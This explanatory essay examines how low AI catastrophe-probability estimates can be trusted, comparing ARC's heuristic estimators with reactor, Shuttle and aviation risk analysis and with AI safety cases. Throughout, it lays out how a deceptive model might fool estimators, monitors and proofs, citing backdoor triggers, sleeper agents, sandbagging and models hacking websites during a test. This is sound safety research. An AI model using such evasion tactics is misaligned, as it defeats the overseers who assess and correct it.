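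The Alignment Research Center argues that producing such a record must in principle take a reasonable amount of computation, because the training process selected the network and therefore already contained the information about how it did so. But the author of the formula chose the secret setting in one explicit step, whereas training repeatedly makes small, unlabeled changes to billions of weights. A deceptive plan might form gradually from changes that each improve some ordinary skill. Collecting the information with a reasonable amount of computation therefore depends on Christiano's second bet, the one with odds below 50-50.

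Watching the training also requires access to all of it. A company that downloads a finished model can't watch how it learned, and a model may keep learning after deployment from documents, users and other AI systems.

### Catastrophes that the detector misses

Even a perfect estimator depends on C, which can fail in both directions.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates missed catastrophes with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners check on the diamond through a camera, so the AI could let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. ARC reasons that even a skilled tamperer might get caught one time in a trillion, and that a good estimator could detect this small chance. If a deceptive M attempts a catastrophe on one input in a million and C recognises one attempt in a trillion, p is 10⁻¹⁸, still far above the 10⁻⁴⁰ of a benign model. This approach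 fails only if M limits itself to catastrophes that C has no chance of recognising.

C may also flag harmless actions, much as slightly altered images can fool an image classifier. Suppose a benign M produces such an action once in 10⁹ inputs, and a deceptive M also produces a harmful action that C flags once in 10¹². The deceptive model's p is then only 0.1% higher than the benign model's. An estimator would need an error below 0.1% to detect the difference. Wu and Hilton's best methods were typically wrong by a factor of several, even on tiny models.

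Christiano suggested a better question for the estimator in a 2026 reply to a comment on *Returning to ARC*. The commenter had asked how anyone would notice that a chess network had decided not to play well. Christiano answered that the estimator would never show that the network wasn't trying, but its estimate of the network's chance of winning would drop in the games where the network held back. For a powerful AI, the equivalent is to estimate the probability that something would look "horribly wrong" if people investigated an incident. That probability should jump when the AI starts trying to take over.

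The investigation could stay hypothetical, as long as someone described it well enough for the estimator to predict its result. The imagined investigators could therefore have far more time and evidence than C, which is a weaker AI system in ARC's default plan. Christiano adds that the investigators could shut down every AI first and choose the moment when the evidence would be most damning.

Christiano admits that the estimated probability stays low if the AI takes over in a way that even a thorough investigation would not reveal. He thinks that reliable answers to the question about a shutdown would provide most of what is needed, but that the method would still be "far from bulletproof". To close this gap, people would need a way to ask about the cause of what they observe, the diamond itself, when they can precisely define only the picture on the camera. Christiano has some ideas about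 how to do this but no complete account.

The question is also much harder to answer than one about chess, where the result depends on two programs and a short list of rules. The result of an investigation depends on people, documents and physical evidence, so the estimator would need the separate model of the outside world that ARC has barely started on.

The other idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to separate actions that look benign because they are benign from actions that M chose because they would look benign. Mike Winer of ARC writes that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that most work on it is on hold.

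### Training the estimate down

ARC plans to train models to lower the estimate. This may make a model safer or only make the estimator less accurate, and the training rewards both equally. If adding 50 redundant checks takes fewer changes to the weights than removing a dangerous goal, training may well add the checks.

Something similar has happened with adversarial training. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, Anthropic's researchers built hidden triggers into language models and then tried to remove them. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* quotes the finding that adversarial training could teach the models to recognise their triggers better, which in effect hid the unsafe behaviour. The red-teamers then saw fewer failures, but the models remained just as dangerous when the real trigger appeared.

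The RSA trigger poses the opposite problem because training hardly affects it. If ordinary accidents contribute 10⁻⁴⁰ to the estimate and the trigger contributes 10⁻³⁰⁵, removing the trigger changes the total by one part in 10²⁶⁵. Training would therefore reduce the accidents but leave the trigger in place. Matolcsi also argues that the signal from such a trigger would be lost in the noise.

Christiano replied that any score based on behaviour is the same for two models that behave identically on the training inputs, even if one of them plans to behave differently later. An estimate based on the model's internals depends on how the model reaches its answers, so it could penalise the plan directly. Another reader of *Returning to ARC* asked why models wouldn't learn to game the explanations instead. Christiano answered that researchers would have to analyse the method against an adversarial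 model that tries to get a low score, including one that does so only to take over later, and confirm that the method still catches it.

That is a reasonable standard, but no existing estimator meets it. The 50 redundant checks alone would cause any method that models one layer at a time, such as cumulant propagation, to fail.

Developers could keep a second estimator out of training and save it for a final check. This preserves some independent evidence, but less than it seems. If both estimators rely on the same independence assumptions, training against one will also make the other's estimates misleading. And if developers retrain whenever a model fails the final check, they will eventually select a model that passes, whether or not it is safe.

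### How much a low estimate should reassure anyone

Suppose the developers treat an estimate above some limit as an alarm. Before seeing the estimate, they think there is a 10% chance that their model is deceptive. The alarm goes off for 60% of deceptive models and 1% of benign ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are deceptive, and 60 of these set off the alarm. The alarm also goes off for 9 of the 900 benign models. An alarm therefore raises the chance of deception from 10% to 60/69, or 87%. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence of safety, because 40 of the remaining 931 models are deceptive and the chance falls only to 4.3%.

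The table repeats the calculation for other rates of detection and keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%.

| Deceptive models that set off the alarm | Chance of deception after an alarm | Chance of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 87% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 36% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the model can cut the detection rate to 5% by using redundant checks, using a trigger outside D, or giving the estimator true but selectively chosen arguments. The absence of an alarm then lowers the chance of deception only from 10% to 9.6%. At a detection rate of 1%, deceptive and benign models set off the alarm equally often, so the estimate provides no information. Similarly, if training against the estimate continues until no model sets off the alarm, the absence of an alarm no longer distinguishes deceptive models from the rest, although training may have made some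 of them safer.

Developers rarely know the detection rate. They could measure it on models they deliberately made deceptive, but a model that became deceptive on its own may hide it better. If they think the rate is equally likely to be 60% or 5%, the average is 32.5%, and detecting nothing lowers the chance of deception to 7%.

This limits the value of a very small estimate. Suppose the estimate is 10⁻¹⁵ and there was no alarm, which leaves a 4.3% chance that the model is deceptive. If half of the deceptive models that escape detection eventually cause a catastrophe, the total risk is about 2%. An estimate of 10⁻³⁰ would not lower that risk unless the smaller estimate were also harder for a deceptive model to produce.

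For the chance that an unflagged model is deceptive to fall to one in a million, the estimator could miss at most about nine of every million deceptive models. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 340,000 deceptive test models with no misses, and the test models would have to hide their deception as well as the real one does. That much confidence would have to come from an argument for why hiding is impossible.

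### Do theorems escape the problem?

A proof is such an argument. If C recognises the harm, the statement "C(M(x)) = 0 for every input x" is false for the model with the RSA trigger, so no correct proof of it exists. This protection doesn't require factoring anything. Selectively chosen arguments also can't make a proof checker accept a false statement.

If a deceptive model obfuscates its weights, a heuristic estimator may give a reassuringly low probability of failure, while a search for a proof fails. The developers then have no certificate, which is safer than having a false one. But the search will probably fail for large benign models too, and developers under pressure to release a product may not want to wait for a proof.

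A deceptive model would do better to attack the statement of the theorem. If its trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, which have about 309 decimal digits each, a proof that covers every input of up to 300 characters doesn't cover the trigger. And if the model helps to write the specification or the world model, it can leave out the one effect it intends to use. People would have to find that omission by reading the statement, and the model would have the same advantage over them as it has over a weak detector.

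Regret bounds cover some kinds of betrayal. An infra-Bayesian learner keeps its guarantee in an environment that turns hostile when someone factors RSA-2048, if one of the learner's hypotheses allows for this. Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm also stays high for the first action after the factors appear, if the theory that predicts a betrayal at that point had enough prior weight.

These guarantees depend on the reward function or on the definition of harm, and the theorem doesn't protect against a mistake in either. If the reward for guarding the diamond depends on the camera picture, an agent that sells the diamond and fakes the picture collects the full reward in every round and so has zero regret.

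## Failure probabilities for reactors, aircraft and the Space Shuttle

Regulators already license nuclear reactors and airliners based on estimates of failure probabilities that nobody can prove and that are too low to measure in advance. These machines are easier to assess than a deceptive model because they don't deceive anyone. Some of the estimates are old enough to compare with what happened later.

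### Fault trees and the 1975 reactor study

In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the US government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed calculating the chance of a disaster from the chances of the small failures leading up to it. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), this didn't work because the engineers could not imagine every path to failure and the statisticians did not know the reactors. In 1964 the company's staff admitted that they had failed.

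The first full attempt was the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led its team of more than 50 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to calculate probabilities for a very large number of chains of component failures and combine them into an overall risk.

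The main tool was the fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. As an invented example, suppose that a reactor loses its emergency cooling if a valve sticks or if two pumps both fail. Each pump fails in one attempt in 100, and the valve sticks in one in 10,000. The analyst multiplies the two pumps' probabilities to get the chance that both fail, which is one in 10,000. Either route is enough to lose the cooling, so adding the valve's probability gives a total of 2 in 10,000.

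The multiplication is correct only if the pumps fail independently. If a flood or a maintenance error disables both of them in one attempt in 1,000, the total is about 12 in 10,000, six times the original figure. Analysts can add a shared cause to the tree as another branch only if they think of it.

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it greatly understated the uncertainty. The data were thin, and the study dealt inadequately with failures that share a cause. On the other hand, it did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The reviewers added that no fault tree can be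 complete, so analysts can only try to show that whatever they left out adds little to the risk.

The panel still judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member doubted that anyone could use it to show, with high confidence, that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established. The NRC then announced that it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study, arguing that its results probably overstated the risk and that, if they understated it, they did so by a factor of less than four.

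The later record is close to that limit. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett count three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 15,080 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's figure. If the study's figure had been right, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 4%. The comparison is rough because the study concerned American reactors, and only the Three Mile Island accident happened at an American reactor.

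Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that the study had covered. The accident at Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time included. Lewis and colleagues had doubted the study's conclusion that accidents started by people contributed almost nothing to the risk. They had also complained that the NRC was neglecting one of the study's better results, that small coolant leaks and human errors were important. Six months later, both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study was therefore more useful for identifying dangers than for estimating the total risk.

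### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

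The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might reduce the failure rate to just under 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

Officials also treated earlier flights as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so it might be three times as deep on the next one.

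Benjamin and colleagues collected NASA's later estimates, along with two that outside consultants made before the accident. The last row of the table comes from a model that NASA built with knowledge of every accident.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew per flight |
|---|---|
| Consultants' engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Consultants using more failure data, 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
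| Managers, as reported by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, as reported by Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| NASA's partial risk assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| NASA's unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA's full risk assessments, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| NASA in hindsight, for the first flight in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was much closer to the actual loss rate, although they had no large trials of the Shuttle to draw on either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this case to argue that the *Challenger* engineers' probabilities differ only in degree from experts' estimates of AI risk, which also rely on judgement.

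The hindsight figures are still estimates. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, the Shuttle had only a 12% chance of surviving the 24 flights before *Challenger*. collectSPACE reports even higher risks for those flights, 1 in 9 and later 1 in 10, which would lower that chance to 7%. Either NASA was lucky or the estimates from its later model are too high.

Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that loose foam, which later destroyed *Columbia*, could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. The paper recommends adding a safety margin for such underestimated risks, especially for new designs. Across the launch systems it covers, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches.

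These corrections come from machines that fail often enough for people to count the failures. There is no similar record of failures to use in choosing a margin for an estimate of 10⁻¹⁵.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the target is so low. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 10⁸ hours in 30 years. Even at the target rate, a critical system has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet during that time, and each aircraft has many such systems.

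The target excludes software faults. Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out and build it to withstand more stress than it will meet. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when an unusual combination of inputs triggers a design mistake, and its success on one input may be little evidence that it will handle a slightly different one. Certifiers therefore check how the developers specified, wrote and tested a program instead of assigning it a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the results of the available methods could not be trusted.

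In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their criticism of DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time. In their paraphrase, the standard required a very low failure probability, conceded that nobody could prove it, and then accepted some other, insufficient method. Some people called this a caricature, but *design for validation* quotes a British regulator admitting that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

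*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that Airbus flight controls with differently designed backups have apparently had no critical failures, despite an enormous amount of flying. This is strong evidence that the engineering is sound, but it became available only after the aircraft had carried passengers for years. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

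### Why testing can't confirm such numbers

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester had no prior opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini derive the probability that it survives another t hours as

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving a million. It would have to run without a failure for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours. A tester who wants to stop sooner must start with good reasons to believe that the program is reliable.

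Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make the same point for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running ten copies in parallel would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure, and running 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

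Computers have since become much faster, and developers can copy an AI model far more easily than an aircraft. The 2011 retrospective accepts that faster computers allow much longer tests, but warns that people then have to worry about whether they can trust the test equipment and whatever judges the answers. For the engineering assistant M, the catastrophe detector C judges the answers.

An alternative is to calculate a low failure rate from higher ones that testers can measure. Several teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system uses the majority output. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three in a trillion inputs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written this way failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.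 Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

Testing may not expose a false assumption that programs fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once every 10⁵ hours, and pairs fail together once every 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. Someone who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

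### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a report giving a probability of catastrophe really gives the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. X can happen when A is true or when A is false, and these cases never overlap, so their probabilities add up to the total. In each case, the probability is the chance of being in that case times the chance of X in it. This gives

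P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the risk estimate in a report is 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻⁵. The total is therefore about 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the reported figure, and it would be almost the same if the reported figure were 10⁻⁴⁰.

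*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a real example of such a figure, from a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far larger. The same formula applies to the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ for M, which came from multiplying the rates of 20 features. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single hidden cause activates all of them on one input in 100, the probability of a catastrophic output is about 10⁻⁵.

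The true flaw rate may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An analysis behind the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, used about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

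That safety report did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found only after the collider had run for five years. The report relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. But nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The corrected analysis still put the risk very low, below 10⁻¹² per year, compared with the original bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹.

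A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the total risk depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give the latter. Their own version of the example uses 1 in 1,000, which gives a total of only 10⁻⁶. They also answer the objection that an error could just as easily make the true risk lower. When an estimate is 10⁻⁹, almost any other value is higher, and the total can fall by at most 10⁻⁹.

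A second argument helps if it fails independently of the first. Two arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed are both flawed once in a million cases, which reduces the second term from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. But this calculation applies the presumption of independence to the arguments themselves, and two analysts who learned the same methods may overlook the same thing.

### The chance that a verified program is perfect

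The same formula applies to proofs. If a proof is correct and its assumptions hold, P(X | A) is zero, but the second term remains. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in the specification, the assumptions or the proof checker, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if there is such an error. The total is again 10⁻⁵. A proof therefore makes people safer than an estimate of 10⁻⁹ only if it is less likely to be wrong or if its errors are less dangerous.

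A proof is likely to contain fewer errors than a heuristic estimate. A checker catches slips in a proof's reasoning, whereas a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong even when every step is valid. The size of this advantage is unclear. The 2011 retrospective criticizes the failure to collect figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. The cache fault in seL4 and the missing registers in CompCert show that this happens, but two cases are not enough to estimate a rate.

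Littlewood and Rushby put the probability of such errors to practical use. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code, so its assessors claimed only that it would fail in at most one emergency in 1,000, not that it was free of faults. The backup, which is much simpler and needs no software, is "possibly perfect", meaning it may have no design fault that could ever make it fail.

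Let p_A be the probability that the primary system fails in a randomly selected emergency, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. The reactor stays on only if both systems fail, which can happen only if the backup is imperfect. Whether it is imperfect depends on how engineers built it, not on which emergency occurs, so the probability that the primary system fails and the backup is imperfect is p_A × p_B. TheTOTAL probability that both systems fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, this limit is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates would not be valid, because some emergencies may be hard for both.

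Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor's beliefs about them are not independent. Suppose an assessor thinks p_A and p_B are either both 1 in 10 or both 1 in 1,000, with equal probability. Multiplying their averages gives about 0.26%, but the average of the two possible products is 0.5%, nearly twice as much.

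An estimate of the probability that a program is perfect also applies to the program's whole life, which is one reason *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives for making one. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a program is imperfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1 in 1,000, however often people use it. If we know only that a program fails at a rate of once per 10⁹ queries, we should expect about ten failures in 10¹⁰ queries.

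### If the system works against its assessors

Ord and colleagues do not consider deliberate fraud. In their examples, a mistake in the argument doesn't make the physical system more dangerous, so 1 in 100 may even overstate the risk when the argument is mistaken. A deceptive model, however, can exploit a flaw in its assessment by causing harm only on inputs that the assessors overlooked. If a flaw makes harm almost certain, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw means a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. A flaw also becomes more likely if training against the estimate has favoured models whose risk it understates.

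Separate safety arguments are also less valuable for AI models than for reactors. A fault in a reactor pump doesn't affect the statistician's calculations, but a model that recognises tests and hides its trigger from the estimator makes both the test results and the probability estimate misleading. Assessors therefore can't multiply the chances that each is wrong to get the chance that both are.

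Littlewood and Rushby's limit has a similar weakness, because it assumes that emergencies occur at random. Suppose M's operators use a large AI monitor as the primary system and a small verified filter as the backup. If M can choose outputs that always get past the monitor, p_A is effectively 1, and the limit rises from 10⁻⁵ to p_B, or 1 in 100. The filter still offers some protection, as long as M had no part in writing its specification.

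Engineers have also relied on warnings. Eroded O-rings were visible long before the *Challenger* accident, and Feynman pointed out that a machine with a substantial failure rate usually has problems and near failures first. Even so, Hamlin found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) that the Shuttle's risk barely improved over its first 25 flights and fell significantly only after events such as the two accidents had made the main dangers obvious. A deceptive model would try not to give such warnings, and after a catastrophe in the Alignment Research Center's sense, nobody would be left to correct the estimate.

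## A safety case for an AI model that rests on an estimate

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) notes that six British industries already use safety cases to present evidence about dangerous systems, and proposes the same format for AI. A developer would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below some limit, for example 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues use "catastrophe" more broadly than the Alignment Research Center does, for events such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They want lower limits for worse outcomes, so the limit for humanity losing all control would be far below 0.1%.

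### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, such as "M will not cause a catastrophe in its first year of use". This claim is too vague to test, so the developers break it down into narrower ones, for instance that no one will steal M's weights and that M will not help anyone build a doomsday device. For each claim, they argue that the claims or evidence below it are enough to support it. The evidence may be a test result, a proof or an estimate of p.

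A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of this structure. For example, "The testers wrote all their prompts in English" is a defeater for a claim about how M treats users in general. The developers have to answer it, perhaps with tests in other languages, or accept it as a remaining doubt.

Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assess each part of a system alone and then the parts together. Two copies of M might each suggest a harmless-looking half of a dangerous plan, which tests of a single copy would miss. For each part, developers can argue that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would stop it, or that it is trustworthy and would not try to cause one. For very advanced systems, developers may have to defer to AI advisers that have earned their trust.

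An estimate of p belongs mainly in an argument for trustworthiness. Such an argument has to account for what Clymer and colleagues call black swans, inputs too rare to appear in the tests but common enough to appear in use. It also has to account for distribution shift, for example when users try harder to jailbreak the model than the testers did.

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may overlook a danger. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft crashed, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to make reviewers focus on possible failures. Clymer and colleagues recommend having both, with independent experts writing the risk case. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates it.

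Developers can assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine the probabilities into an overall figure. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried this for an argument that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, although trying to do so can improve the case. To make the judgements easier to reproduce, they used language models instead of experts in a Delphi panel, where members normally give estimates, compare reasons and revise. Agreement among the models is weak evidence if they learned from much the same text, since they may share the same mistakes.

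### What Anthropic's risk report rests on

According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), Anthropic's 2025 report on possible sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was the first safety case from a leading developer to address misalignment. The report took six months and required information from hundreds of people. The usual arguments from capability, alignment and control proved inadequate for current models.

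The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims, none of which gives a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic grades them in words instead. For example, it calls severe unknown misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour "very unlikely".

The report contains a formula that multiplies the probability that a type of misalignment occurs by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure the terms. The claims together imply a "very low" risk, which Anthropic raised to "low" because it had become less certain. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In effect, Anthropic allowed for the chance that its argument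 was wrong, without quantifying it.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to scheme without leaving traces for monitors to find. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, so the terms of the formula are related.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model has covert capabilities. If it has none, the chance of serious hidden misalignment is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop the harm is 1 in 100. If it has them, those chances are 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. Multiplying the weighted average chance of misalignment by the weighted average chance of safeguard failure gives a risk of about 0.02%. Calculating the risk separately with and without covert capabilities, then taking the weighted average, gives 0.25%, about 12 times as much.

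Some evidence suggests that the monitoring misses things. thezvi points out that Anthropic ran a test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. That is a rate of about one in 47,000, which is high enough to measure by counting. Nobody noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another lapse, which lasted eleven months. An estimate of how often the filters fail would not have applied during that time, because they were off. Anthropic downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February.

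Outside the report, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has given a probability of catastrophe. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes him as putting it above 10% within the next decade. This is his personal judgement about future AI in general, and he considers the risk from existing models low.

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's verdicts but doubted some of the support for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on the risk that models automate research. It concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's rating of "very low", but it accepted the rating on other grounds. On the August report, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from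 the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In March, METR had also accepted, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR based this judgment partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident, though a deceptive model waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same record.

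Reviewers can also check only what a developer shares with them. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August section on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not the underlying data. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, but according to Maxwell, Anthropic said in September that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security organisations outside the United States.

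A low-probability estimate would be most useful for Anthropic's fourth claim, which concerns unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, for example when a model acts only on a rare signal. Anthropic rates the expected harm as low but is less confident of this than of its claim about broad misalignment. thezvi describes the supporting arguments as mostly an appeal to experience.

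### A worked case for the engineering assistant

Suppose M's developers want to claim that the probability of a catastrophe is below 0.1% in a year with at most 10¹⁰ queries. The limit is Clymer and colleagues' example, and most of the other numbers here are invented.

The developers first test the detector C on many kinds of catastrophic plans written by specialists, and conclude that C would flag at least half of M's catastrophic actions. The true failure rate is then at most 2p. They also accept a 1% chance that C misses a whole class of catastrophes. If it does, they estimate a 2% chance that M causes one during the year.

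Next the developers build the input distribution D from ordinary traffic, known attacks, and scenarios in which M might conclude that testing is over. The estimator returns a p of 10⁻¹⁸. In earlier trials its estimates were never more than ten times too low, so they use 10⁻¹⁷.

To account for distribution shift, they assume, as in the ratio argument, that no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in use as under D. There is a 2% chance that this assumption is wrong, perhaps because someone publishes an unusual jailbreak, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if the assumption is wrong.

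The developers also allow a 1% chance that the method contains an honest mistake, such as an overlooked relation between two features, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. Deception must be counted separately. With the figures from the earlier example, a 10% initial chance that M is deceptive falls to 4.3% when the estimate raises no alarm. Suppose half of such models would act within the year.

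| Source of risk | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the estimate covers | 10⁻¹⁷ × 2 × 1,000 × 10¹⁰ | 0.02% |
| Catastrophes that C can't recognise | 1% × 2% | 0.02% |
| Inputs beyond the allowance for shift | 2% × 5% | 0.1% |
| An honest mistake in the estimate | 1% × 1% | 0.01% |
| A deceptive model that set off no alarm | 4.3% × 50% | 2.15% |
| Total | | 2.3% |

The total is 23 times the limit, and deception accounts for more than nine tenths of it. Lowering the estimate from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻³⁰ would reduce the total only from 2.30% to 2.28%, while raising it to 10⁻¹⁶ would add about two percentage points. So p has to be low enough to make the first row negligible, but lowering it further barely reduces the total.

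The estimate helps the safety case more in the last row. Without an alarm, the chance of deception would still be 10% and the risk in that row would be 5%. The estimate more than halves this risk, the largest in the table, provided that the alarm really catches 60% of deceptive models.

The developers can also use this table to decide where to work, which is partly why Barrett and colleagues proposed a way to rank defeaters. Suppose that other evidence about M's training lowers the initial chance of deception from 10% to 1%, and a separate monitor stops nine in ten of a deceptive model's attempts. The last row then falls to 0.02% and the total to 0.17%. Most of the remaining risk comes from unexpected inputs. If auditors notice a new kind of input and suspend M in time in nine cases out of ten, that row falls to 0.01% and the total to 0.08%, just inside the limit.

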